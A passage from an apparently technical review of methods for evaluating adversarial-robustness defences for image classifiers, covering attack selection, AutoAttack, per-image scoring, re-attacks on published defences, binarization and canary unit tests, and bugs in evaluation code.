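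Later work continued to use both the surrogate method and MimicDiffusion. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses surrogate gradients in all its experiments, citing Lee and Kim's finding that they give a stronger attack than the adjoint method. Surrogate gradients are reasonable when memory is limited, but a final check with exact gradients could lower the scores by a few points. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports 9.18 points more robust accuracy than MimicDiffusion under a max-norm PGD attack. That lead is weak evidence that the newer defence is robust, because MimicDiffusion's own robust accuracy fell so far once the attack included guidance gradients.

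## Choosing attacks that are strong enough for the defence

An attack can have correct gradients, enough steps and proper averaging and still be unsuited to a particular defence. It may maximise a loss that the defence has flattened, or rely on confidence scores that the defence distorts. An evaluation therefore needs several attacks that would fail for different reasons, and at least one designed for that defence.

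### Attacks with different weaknesses

One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 was a group of networks trained to disagree with one another. Its developers had tested it against many attacks, including PGD, BIM and MIM. BIM is PGD without the random starting point and MIM is PGD with momentum, so, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, if one of them fails the others probably will too. They first strengthened PGD by using larger steps, more steps and three runs per image, which cut accuracy from 48% to 7%. They then switched to the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

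| Attack | What its failure helps to rule out | Where it is weak itself |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with a second loss | A loss whose gradient vanishes | Needs usable gradients |
| PGD towards each wrong class in turn | A search that wavers between wrong classes | Slow with many classes |
| Several random starts | An unlucky starting point | Masked gradients |
| Gradient-free attack using confidence scores | Masked gradients | Randomised models, distorted scores |
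| Label-only attack | Masked gradients and distorted scores | Randomised models, very many queries |
| Transfer from a similar model | Anything that obstructs a search on the defended model | Often fails even on weak models |

The choice of attack loss can also heavily affect the scores of defences other than defensive distillation. On one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, AutoPGD left 89.48% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with a loss based on differences between logits.

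Targeted attacks are worth running even when the claim concerns any wrong answer, because searching for one wrong class at a time is often easier. Croce and Hein compared AutoPGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn with an untargeted version run from five random starts. The targeted version reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in one case to 35.93% instead of 48.41%. Part of this difference may have come from the extra computation, since nine runs take more than five.

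Gradient-free attacks try changes to the input and use only the resulting model scores. When one of them beats PGD, researchers usually suspect masked gradients, but the result is not conclusive evidence of them. Croce and Hein found that a gradient-free attack reduced accuracy more than any of three white-box attacks on eight of nine MNIST models. One of the eight was the original adversarially trained model, where the difference was two points.

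A defence can also stop score-based attacks by accident, for example by rounding its confidence scores. Label-only attacks avoid this problem because they use only the predicted class. Carlini and colleagues note that one of them, the Boundary Attack, often finds changes about as small as the best white-box attacks do, but needs many more queries.

For a transfer attack, the evaluator makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the defended one. The substitute should be as similar as possible to the defended model and confident in its wrong answers. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues say that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks usually cannot disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. The k-winners-take-all paper relied on transfer as the strongest kind of black-box attack. It claimed 50.0% accuracy for its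 adversarially trained model, but an attack on the model itself reduced this to 0.16%.

An evaluation should also include an attack that the developers did not use in training, because adversarial training can overfit to the attack that generates its training examples.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack packages some of this variety into one program. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

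1. AutoPGD with cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. AutoPGD with a targeted logit loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches each of those nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a gradient-free random search with 5,000 queries.

AutoPGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. In a 100-step run, it checks progress after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, then more often. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the previous check. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy, AutoPGD outperformed the best of the six on 32 models, and most of the models on which it did worse had masked gradients.

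The logit loss, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose the logits are 10 for the correct class, then 8 and 3. The loss is −2/7, or −0.29. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, its answers stay the same and so does this loss. Cross-entropy would now face a gap of 200 between the top two logits, which is enough for its gradient to round to zero. The targeted version also uses the fourth-highest logit, so it needs at least four classes.

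Croce and Hein used the same settings for every dataset, model and norm. Fixed settings save work and keep researchers from choosing, perhaps without noticing, values that favour their own defence. The four attacks differ in reliability. On the model where it did worst, targeted AutoPGD left accuracy less than 12 points higher than the strongest of the four did. The corresponding gaps were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for AutoPGD with cross-entropy. *Less is more* notes that the separate effects of AutoAttack's ensemble, random starts and averaging had not been studied in detail.

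Papers that report using AutoAttack may have run different attacks. In the *AutoAttack* documentation, Croce and Hein (2020) describe a version for randomised defences that keeps only the two AutoPGD attacks, so it has no gradient-free attack. This version makes both attacks untargeted and averages 20 gradients per step. Users can also select any subset of the attacks, so a paper should state the version and settings.

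Since September 2021, AutoAttack's code has included automatic checks for models on which the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. The program can save a log of the run, and an auditor should ask for it along with any warnings. The results of the separate attacks can also show a problem, such as a large drop in accuracy from Square Attack after the white-box attacks have finished. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, which ranks defences using AutoAttack, noticed a drop of more than ten percentage points for a k-winners-take-all model. AutoAttack's final accuracy figure was 18.50%, but running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%.

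RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because no standard attack evaluates them reliably. AutoAttack is also poorly suited to detectors, because an attack on a detector has to fool the classifier and avoid rejection, and AutoAttack is designed only to fool the classifier.

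A defence can also block gradient-based and black-box attacks at once. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that black-box attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles whose members mask gradients. Against such an ensemble, AutoPGD has no useful gradient, and Square Attack, the usual backup, cannot be trusted either.

### Scoring each image against every attack

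An attacker can try every attack on an image and keep whichever works, so the image should count as robust only if all of them fail. For a set of attacks 𝒜, the score is

$$R_{\mathcal A}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{A\in\mathcal A}\mathbf 1[f(A(x_i))=y_i]$$

Many papers instead calculate the accuracy under each attack and report the lowest. That figure can never be below the correct one, and it can be far above it. In this invented example, three attacks run on the same ten images:

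| Images | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, targeted | Gradient-free | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong | no |
| 2, 3 | wrong | right | right | no |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | no |
| 5, 6 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 8, 9 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 10 | right | right | right | yes |
| **Accuracy** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** | **10%** |

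The best single attack leaves 60%, but only one image survives all three.

Real gaps tend to be smaller. In Croce and Hein's main results, combining the attacks lowered accuracy by at most 3.8 points compared with the best single attack, because strong attacks mostly break the same images. The gap will be larger when every attack is mediocre, which is also when an evaluation most needs correcting. Applying the rule requires no extra attack runs if the code saves a result for each image and attack.

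The 2019 guide recommends the same rule, though its formula for the wrong method has a maximum over images that must be a mistake for an average. Averaging over the attacks is even worse, because adding a useless attack then raises the robustness score. Croce and colleagues list this among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

Each random start, target class and loss counts as a separate attempt under this rule. If the defence is randomised, the evaluator must score the chosen images again with fresh noise.

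### Thirteen defences attacked again in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences to cover a wide range of ideas. They write in the abstract that all thirteen had attempted adaptive evaluations, but in the text that four of the papers contained none. By either count, most of the developers had tried to attack their own defence with its design in mind, but their attacks were too weak.

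The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of the defences, two of which came in two versions. The budget was about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Original attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% |
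| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 50% | 32% |
| Robust detectors with a classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Robust detectors alone | 55% | 37% |

Five more fell to 1.5% or less on CIFAR-10. For the remaining two, the measure was the size of the change an attacker needed. Fooling a defence that compresses images took a median of 14.8 altered pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model. A defence for speech recognition raised the required change in the sound wave only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

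**The Odds are Odd** is a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the model's logits change. Let t be the predicted class and i any other class. The detector measures how far noise δ reduces the lead of t over i:

$$D_i(x)=\big[z_t(x)-z_i(x)\big]-\mathbb E_{\delta}\big[z_t(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

The detector rejects the image if this drop is too large for any i. Suppose an ordinary photograph has a lead of 8, which noise reduces to 7, a drop of 1. PGD keeps raising the loss after the model is wrong, so it might produce a lead of 30 that noise reduces to 10, a drop of 20. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just across the boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1. Noise moves the image back across the boundary and reduces the average lead to −5, a drop of 5.1. The detector can catch both attacks because their drops are larger than the ordinary photograph's.

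Its developers did adapt PGD by averaging over the noise. This made the wrong answer more stable, but the attack was still maximising confidence, which is one of the things that gives it away. Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective instead. They picked an ordinary image x* from another class and altered x until its logits matched, by minimising

$$\|z(x')-z(x^*)\|_2^2$$

The altered image then had the logits of a normal image, so it looked normal to the detector. The attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector was claimed to catch 71.4% of attacks, but it caught 17% of these images, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. Averaging the new objective over the noise reduced detection to 0%.

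**Robust detectors** had a much better original evaluation, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to survive. A classifier predicts a class, and an adversarially trained detector for that class then accepts or rejects the image. The developers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. If the classifier predicts "cat" and the attack raises the score of the "dog" detector, the attack improves its loss without getting closer to fooling the defence, because the "cat" detector still rejects the image.

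For each of the nine wrong classes, the repaired attack pushes the classifier to that class and then raises the score of that class's detector. It keeps the best of the nine results. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images.

ME-Net randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. The original evaluation sensibly used BPDA for the reconstruction, but did not average the gradient over the random deletions at each step. An attack that did both cut accuracy from 35% to 15%. The adversarially trained version kept 32% accuracy, less than the 40% or more that the same network achieves with adversarial training alone. This is probably because the attack used in training had the same weakness.

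ME-Net's developers had also designed two adaptive attacks, both much weaker than PGD with BPDA. Being weaker than a standard attack was a sign that they were badly adapted, and the developers should have tried again. The evaluation of Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images, had a similar warning sign. Its adaptive attack left accuracy at about 57%, only six points lower than under an attack that ignored the defence. The adaptive attack averaged several finished adversarial examples, each from a search that had already gone wrong. Averaging the gradients at every step instead reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the model without the defence.

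None of the repairs required a new technique, and the new attacks were simpler than the originals. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with plain gradient ascent on the whole defence and adding complications only when it fails, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose. One developer team had combined four loss terms in its attack, two of them non-differentiable. A binary search between the original image and a confidently misclassified one worked better, reducing accuracy to under 1%.

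They regard AutoAttack as a useful check but not a substitute for designing attacks by hand. Croce and Hein had run it on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded on two that the hand-designed attacks broke completely. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum, so the two groups largely agree on its role.

Adapting an attack may only require using the right gradient. Kassis and colleagues did this in 2025 when they included the guidance routes in their attack on MimicDiffusion.

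### The Sabre dispute over "adaptive"

Diallo and Patras wrote in the Sabre paper that the defence is "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks". Carlini objected that the paper contains no adaptive attack. Diallo and Patras replied that they had used the term to mean attacks that choose the most suitable method for each sample, possibly from several options. They considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside the paper's scope and left them for future work.

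Sabre's authors describe something close to AutoAttack with image-by-image scoring. This is a sound way to combine attacks, and it is adaptive in the everyday sense, but none of the attacks changes in response to how Sabre works. The 2019 guide defined adaptive attackers as those who adapt to the details of a defence to disprove its claims, and by 2024 this was the standard meaning. According to Carlini, Sabre's paper never gives its own definition, so readers would have taken the sentence as a much stronger claim than its authors say they intended.

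Carlini makes a small slip when he says that the phrase "adaptive attack" never appears in the AutoAttack paper, then quotes Croce and Hein calling AutoAttack and adaptive attacks "complementary". The quotation supports his main point better than the phrase's absence would have.

Diallo and Patras also told Carlini that Sabre was meant to resist only the attacks considered in the paper. He answered that hundreds of defences already meet that standard, and that a published defence will face attacks its authors did not choose.

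The second dispute concerns gradient-free attacks. Diallo and Patras said their threat model covered only gradient-based, white-box attacks, and so excluded gradient-free attacks, label-only attacks and random noise. Carlini replied that anyone who can compute a gradient can ignore it and use only the loss.

Authors may limit the threat model, for instance by assuming an attacker who cannot see the model's weights. But Diallo and Patras assumed an attacker who knows everything, then ruled out methods that use less of that knowledge. No real attacker would follow such a rule. If the restriction stands, the paper should state that its claim covers only a particular family of algorithms.

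Both sides seem to have overlooked that standard AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which is gradient-free. Diallo and Patras list AutoAttack among their tests, so they may already have run one of the gradient-free attacks that they called out of scope and that Carlini said were missing. AutoAttack's version for randomised defences does not include Square Attack, which is another reason for papers to name the version they used.

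### When to stop

Telling authors to try harder gives them no stopping point, because a reviewer can always ask for one more attack and no number of failed attacks proves that a defence is robust. The 2019 guide asks authors to imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker, a standard that no finite evaluation can meet. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so a fixed list of attacks would give authors a stopping point but wouldn't rule out weak defences.

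Their own work on the robust detectors shows a sensible way to decide when to stop attacking. They stopped with one version at 11% and the other at 37%, and gave four reasons for doubting that a better attack would lower the figures much. The defence was simple, with no obvious source of masked gradients. Its detectors had learned recognisable features, as other robust models do. The attacks were simple enough to leave little room for mistakes. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts gained only one more percentage point. Readers can examine these reasons, and those who disagree know where to look for a stronger attack.

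It is reasonable to ask authors for the same kind of case. They should explain why their defence might make existing attacks fail without being robust, and report an attack aimed at each explanation, including the attempts that did not work. Their best adaptive attack should do at least as well as AutoAttack where AutoAttack applies, and running it with more computation should barely change the result. Nobody can expect them to use attacks that do not exist yet. For example, the Brendel–Bethge attack was not available when the diverse ensemble was published, but PGD was, and running it properly would have brought the ensemble down to 7%.

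## Testing the attack on models with known weaknesses

An attack can converge, match AutoAttack's results and still be too weak for a particular defence. Running it on a model that certainly has adversarial examples can reveal this. If the attack misses them, its failure to break the real defence is not evidence of robustness. Researchers call this a unit test, after the programming term for a small check with a known right answer.

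### Undefended, reduced and known-broken models

The simplest target is the same network without the defence. A sound attack should reduce an undefended CIFAR-10 network to about 0% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. If it leaves 40%, the attack code is faulty. Reaching 0% is weaker evidence, because the attack may still fail on whatever the defence adds. The PGD code in Sabre's first release would probably have passed this test, since the faulty wrapper was around its preprocessor, which an undefended network doesn't have.

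Carlini and colleagues recommend a harder test that removes only part of the defence. Many defences combine components meant to stop attacks with others that repair the side effects of those components. The attack should succeed when only the repair components remain. If it fails, they are obstructing it by accident. The attack should also succeed when a setting that supposedly makes attacks harder is turned down.

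In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) removed components of the defence to find out why an attack had failed. The defence classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and uses a step called CrossMax to combine the class scores from several layers of the network. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all the scores for that class. The defence uses the third-highest result for each class. The gradient therefore comes from only a few of the scores at a time, and a small change to the image can alter which ones.

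When Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, their attack reliably succeeded. Either CrossMax supplied all the robustness or it was masking the gradients. To find out which, they tested the full defence on the images that fooled the simplified model. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.6%, compared with 54.0% when they ran PGD directly on the full defence, so CrossMax had been masking gradients. They then reduced accuracy to 11.3% by averaging over the defence's randomness, taking more steps and changing the loss. Under AutoAttack, which the defence's developers had used, accuracy was 61.8%.

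Authors who invent an attack for their own defence should also run it on defences that others have already broken and on models built to be insecure. Carlini and colleagues warn that it is easy to design an attack that would never work on any model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, which runs different implementations of existing attacks under the same conditions and ranks them. A high rank is a good reason to choose an implementation, but it doesn't show that the attack suits a new defence.

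### The binarization test

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turn the defence itself into a model with a known weakness. Most classifiers consist of a feature extractor f\*, which is every layer except the last, and a final linear layer that turns the features into class scores. The binarization test keeps f\* and replaces the final layer with a new one that has only two classes. It does this separately for each test image x_c:

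1. Sample points inside the ε-ball, the set of all images within the perturbation budget. These points and the original image get the label 0.
2. Sample a point x_b on the edge of the ball and label it 1.
3. Run all the points through f\* and train a linear readout g to separate the two labels. If g cannot get every point right, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the combined model h.
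5. Try random points from the ball, about as many as the number of times the attack queried the model.

The combined model has an adversarial example by construction:

$$h=g\circ f^{*},\qquad h(x_c)=0,\qquad h(x_b)=1,\qquad \|x_b-x_c\|_\infty=\varepsilon$$

Any permitted image with the label 1 counts as a success, so the attack doesn't have to find x_b itself. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the pass mark at 0.95.

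Keeping f\* leaves most of the obstacles to the attack in place, including any preprocessing. The PGD attack on Sabre's third release never left its starting point. If it started from the original image, it would score 0, because h labels that image 0.

The new readout can remove obstacles in the final layer, so Zimmermann and colleagues rescale its weights to keep the logits in their original range. If a defence's final layer isn't linear, the test needs the same kind of readout as the original. They managed this for a group of readouts and for a classifier that picks the nearest of several fixed points, but expect it to be hard or impossible for some designs.

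Some attacks cannot run unchanged on a model with two classes. AutoAttack's logit loss, for example, needs at least three classes. An evaluator who substitutes another loss is no longer testing the one used in the paper.

### Defences with a detector

If a defence rejects suspicious inputs, an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. The regular version of the test therefore keeps drawing edge points until it finds one that the detector accepts. Some attacks also need an ordinary image from another class to imitate. For these, the test supplies accepted points from outside the ball, at 1.75 times the budget, and trains the readout to give them the label 1.

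The detector was tuned for the original task and may reject almost nothing on the new one. If so, an attack that ignores the detector can pass. An attack therefore has to pass both the regular version of the test and the inverted version, which reverses the detector's decision. In the inverted version, the planted point is one that the detector originally flagged, and the attack must find an image that would be flagged.

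ML-LOO is a detector that analyses how much each part of the input contributes to the model's answer. An evaluation of it failed both tests, with scores of 0.26 and 0.63. The attack used in that evaluation ignored the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that fooled the classifier while imitating the features of an ordinary image. It scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

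Anyone who reimplements the detector test should follow the description in the main text, because the pseudocode defines 1 as "detected" but then requires a 1 for points that should go undetected. The appendix also swaps the symbols for two distances.

### What the thirteen evaluations showed

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The remaining two were ML-LOO and a training method by Sarkar and colleagues. The attack used to evaluate the training method scored only 0.04 on the test, and its code let the network's normalisation statistics keep changing during the attack. Freezing these statistics and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score and cut the method's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or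 less.

Pintor and colleagues' six indicators of attack failure apply mainly to attacks that follow gradients, while the binarization test works for any attack because it measures only whether the attack succeeds. The test doesn't identify why an attack failed, so in the Sarkar case someone still had to read the code to find the cause.

Two evaluations passed the test despite known faults, for different reasons. One was the attack on EMPIR, a defense that combines networks of different numerical precision. The attack moved images away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label, so if the model had already misclassified an image, the attack could correct the mistake. The test cannot catch this bug because its classifier h always classifies the original image correctly, which makes the predicted and true labels the same. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to an integration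 bug, where a working function is called with the wrong inputs.

The other defense that wrongly passed the test was feature scattering, a form of adversarial training. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of its test models, even with 9,999 inner points instead of the usual 999. Calling this a failure of the test is a little harsh, since the high random score already indicates that the result is inconclusive.

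Better attacks existed for all thirteen defences, but four of those attacks also failed the test. All four had greatly reduced the defences' robust accuracy, so an attack can fail the test and still be useful. Failure suggests that a stronger attack may exist. The developers of the Mixup inference attack had said that it could be improved. Two of the other three were standard attacks from AutoAttack's collection and had not been adapted to the defence.

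All thirteen original evaluations turned out to be weak, so the study shows how often the test catches a weak evaluation but not how often it would reject a sound one. The four failures among the better attacks can't be used to estimate that second rate either, because nobody knows how much further the robust accuracy of those defences could fall.

### Setting the difficulty

More inner points make the test harder because the readout learns to label more of the ball as 0, while more edge points make it easier by planting more adversarial examples. Many positions of the readout's decision boundary separate the training points perfectly, and moving the boundary closer to the planted point also makes the test harder because it leaves a smaller adversarial region for the attack to find.

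Zimmermann and colleagues generally used one edge point and put the boundary 99.9% of the way, in feature space, from the nearest inner point to the edge point. They also placed the edge point at a corner of the ball, where every pixel changes by the full budget. For the random search, they tried 200 points inside the ball and 200 at its corners, because including the corners made the search much more successful.

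Results on one defence show why a hard setting is useful. The defence had 32.32% accuracy under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under AutoPGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the boundary moved closer to the planted point, the test scores of PGD and AutoPGD fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.0. The hard setting therefore separated the best attack from the other two without anyone needing to know the defence's true robustness.

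A test can also be too hard. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify 260 planted inputs, while using adversarial training to make other inputs robust. AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each missed 206 of the 260. On two of the networks, the planted inputs lay on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, with perturbation budgets of 0.2 and 0.5. Missing such a small target is weak evidence of how an attack would perform on an ordinary defence.

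Zhou and colleagues hid the examples because they were testing verifiers, programs that try to prove that no adversarial example exists. If a verifier reports a proof for an input with a planted adversarial example, the proof is wrong, however well the example is hidden. Three established verifiers reported such false proofs, two of them because they shared a software package that gave wrong results when a network's pooling windows overlapped.

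For attacks, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and making the test easier until the attack succeeds nearly every time. If no setting achieves this, the attack fails. Otherwise, the evaluator compares the attack with random search at that setting:

| Attack | Random search | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always succeeds | Rarely succeeds | The attack passes |
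| Nearly always succeeds | Often succeeds | The test is too easy to show anything |
| Often fails | Rarely succeeds | The attack is too weak, or the test is too hard |
| Often fails | Often succeeds | The attack is no better than guessing |

Because this procedure lets authors lower the difficulty until their attack passes, a test score means little without the settings and the random-search result.

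The score also can't be used to correct a robustness figure, because an attack may find planted examples more or less easily than real ones. The original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere found the planted example on only 60% of images. AutoAttack had left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so 38.2% of images were misclassified. If those were 60% of the vulnerable images, the true share would be about 64%, leaving 36% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reduced accuracy to 10.9%.

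The binarization test also doesn't detect attacks that exceed the budget. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' own attack ran in several stages and measured the budget from the output of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so its changes could be ten times larger than allowed. Such an attack would do well on the test unless the evaluator also checked that each image was within the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug, and this report gives the corrected results.

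### Canaries planted during training

Jung and Szyller propose planting the weakness earlier, in the training data. They give some training images a wrong label and train the defended model as usual. If the model learns the wrong label for an image, they attack that image to make the model predict the true label. They call these relabelled images canaries, a term from privacy research.

They choose images that a reference model, trained on the original data, gets right but that seem easy to push across a decision boundary. The new label ỹ is the reference model's second choice. If m(x) is the lead of the true class over ỹ in logits, they select the images with the lowest values of

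$$s(x)=m(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

The score estimates how low a permitted change could push the lead if the gradient stayed constant. With a lead of 2, gradient entries whose sizes add up to 100 and a budget of 8/255, the score is 2 − 3.1 = −1.1, so a permitted change should be enough to make ỹ win.

In the main experiment, Jung and Szyller relabelled 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as canaries, then trained a model using Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. The model learned the wrong label for 67.40% of the canaries, and 20 steps of PGD restored the true label on 91.10% of those. The ordinary attack success rate on test images was only 36.82%. They conclude that the canaries expose failures that standard evaluation largely misses.

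The two percentages measure different things, though. The canary attack turns a wrong answer into a right one, which is the reverse of what an ordinary attack does. Robust accuracy already counts the wrong answer as a failure, and correcting it does not make the model less robust. A recovered canary is arguably still a failure of adversarial training, if the training is supposed to protect whatever label it was given, but it is not the failure that users of the defence worry about.

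Jung and Szyller's control experiment makes the 91.10% less striking. They matched each canary with a training image of the same class and a similar score, but didn't change the matched image's label. The model still gave 119 of these 500 images the reference model's second-choice label, and the attack restored the true label on 118 of the 119, or 99.16%. It also needed smaller changes on average, 2.82/255 compared with 3.87/255 for the canaries. High recovery is therefore normal for misclassified images of this kind, and planting canaries mainly produced more of them.

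Comparisons between defences depend heavily on the denominator. TRADES and MART are two variants of adversarial training, and the last column here divides by all 500 canaries instead of only those whose wrong label the model learned:

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Wrong labels learned | Recovered, of those learned | Recovered, of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 51.31% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
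| MART | 52.72% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

By Jung and Szyller's measure, TRADES looks much better than the Mądry method. Counted over all 500 canaries, it looks slightly worse.

Earlier work suggests why the methods learn wrong labels at such different rates. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested TRADES and the Mądry method on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy, while the Mądry method failed to converge. TRADES includes a loss on the unaltered images, so the model can learn their labels first and become robust later. The Mądry method trains only on altered images, and its gradients were too unstable to fit random labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that robust training tends not to memorise mislabelled images. A canary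 score therefore partly measures how a training method handles wrong labels, rather than how well the resulting model resists attacks on correctly labelled images.

Memorising wrong labels can create adversarial examples. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that, with enough training data, fitting randomly mislabelled examples guarantees some adversarial vulnerability. Jung and Szyller's canaries barely changed robust accuracy on the test set, but a weakness near a canary may still result from the relabelling.

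Canaries didn't become easier to recover when the model learned them better, either. In another experiment with the Mądry method, Jung and Szyller put either one or ten copies of each canary in the training set. Going from one copy to ten raised the share of wrong labels learned from 25.0% to 60.2%, but recovery fell from 65.60% to 35.88%. Recovery with one copy was almost the same as the 65.96% for comparable images left out of training. Jung and Szyller don't explain why one copy gave 65.60% here but 91.10% in the main experiment, even though the selection rule was apparently the same.

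Canaries can't serve as a unit test for the attack, because nothing guarantees that a permitted change will restore a canary's true label. If PGD fails, the attack may be weak or the model may robustly predict the wrong label. In the binarization test, a permitted adversarial example always exists, so if the attack doesn't find one, the attack is at fault. Auditing with canaries also requires retraining, so it doesn't examine the model behind a paper's published figures. It is probably most useful for studying how a training method handles mislabelled or unusual images.

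Canaries have a firmer role in privacy research because they test a stated guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example, so an audit that measures more leakage than that proves something is wrong. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) refuted one system's guarantee in this way, with 99.9999999% confidence, and traced the problem to a bug in the code. Privacy researchers also test audits on code with known bugs. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) detected several such bugs but notes that its audit would probably miss a bug in how the training code samples data.

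The closest equivalent in robustness is a certified defence. Jung and Szyller ran the audit on two of these and recovered no canary within its certified radius, so they did not refute any certificate. The canaries had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images, as images close to a decision boundary should. For one of the defences, the average radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images.

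## Reviewing the evaluation code and attack libraries

A failed unit test rarely identifies the faulty line. To find it, a reviewer can follow one test image, such as a CIFAR-10 cat, through the code from the file on disk to the final percentage, printing the result of each stage. Most of the bugs don't stop the program from running normally, but a line or two of code can catch many of them.

### Loading the image and setting the budget

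The first things to print are the smallest and largest pixel values, because images may reach the attack on a scale from 0 to 255, from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. Most code also normalises images by subtracting an average from each pixel and dividing by a standard deviation, which is about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. This makes distances between images about four times as large, so the perturbation budget must be multiplied by the same factor.

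Suppose μ = 0.5, σ = 0.25 and the code applies ε = 8/255 after normalisation. A pixel of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/0.25 = 0.4. The attack may raise it by 8/255, or 0.0314, to 0.4314. Converting back gives 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4314 = 0.6078, so the pixel has moved by only 0.0078:

$$\delta_{\text{pixel}}=\sigma\,\delta_{\text{normalised}}=0.25\times\frac{8}{255}=\frac{2}{255}$$

The paper would report robust accuracy at 8/255 when the attacker had a budget of only 2/255. This example and the other mistakes in the table are illustrative, and all assume an intended budget of 8/255.

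| Budget in the code | Pixel scale during the attack | Real budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0 to 1 | 8/255 | Unaffected |
| 8/255 | Normalised, σ = 0.25 | 2/255 | Too high |
| 8/255 | −1 to 1 | 4/255 | Too high |
| 8/255 | 0 to 255 | 0.03/255 | Close to clean accuracy |
| 8 | 0 to 1 | Unlimited | Too low |

It is safest to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack always works on pixels from 0 to 1. This also prevents a clipping bug. With these values of μ and σ, normalised pixels run from −2 to 2, so code that clips them to the usual range of 0 to 1 forces every original pixel into the range 0.5 to 0.75. Black areas turn mid-grey, a change far larger than the budget allows, and the defence looks weaker than it is.

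The settings in the code should also match those in the paper. They did not match in DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences that Ling and colleagues presented in 2019. Carlini (2019), in an early draft of *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, found that the DEEPSEC paper gave ε = 0.05 for one CIFAR-10 attack, while the instructions with the code suggested 0.1. For another attack, the paper gave a pixel range of −0.5 to 0.5, but the code used 0 to 1.

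### The model and the label

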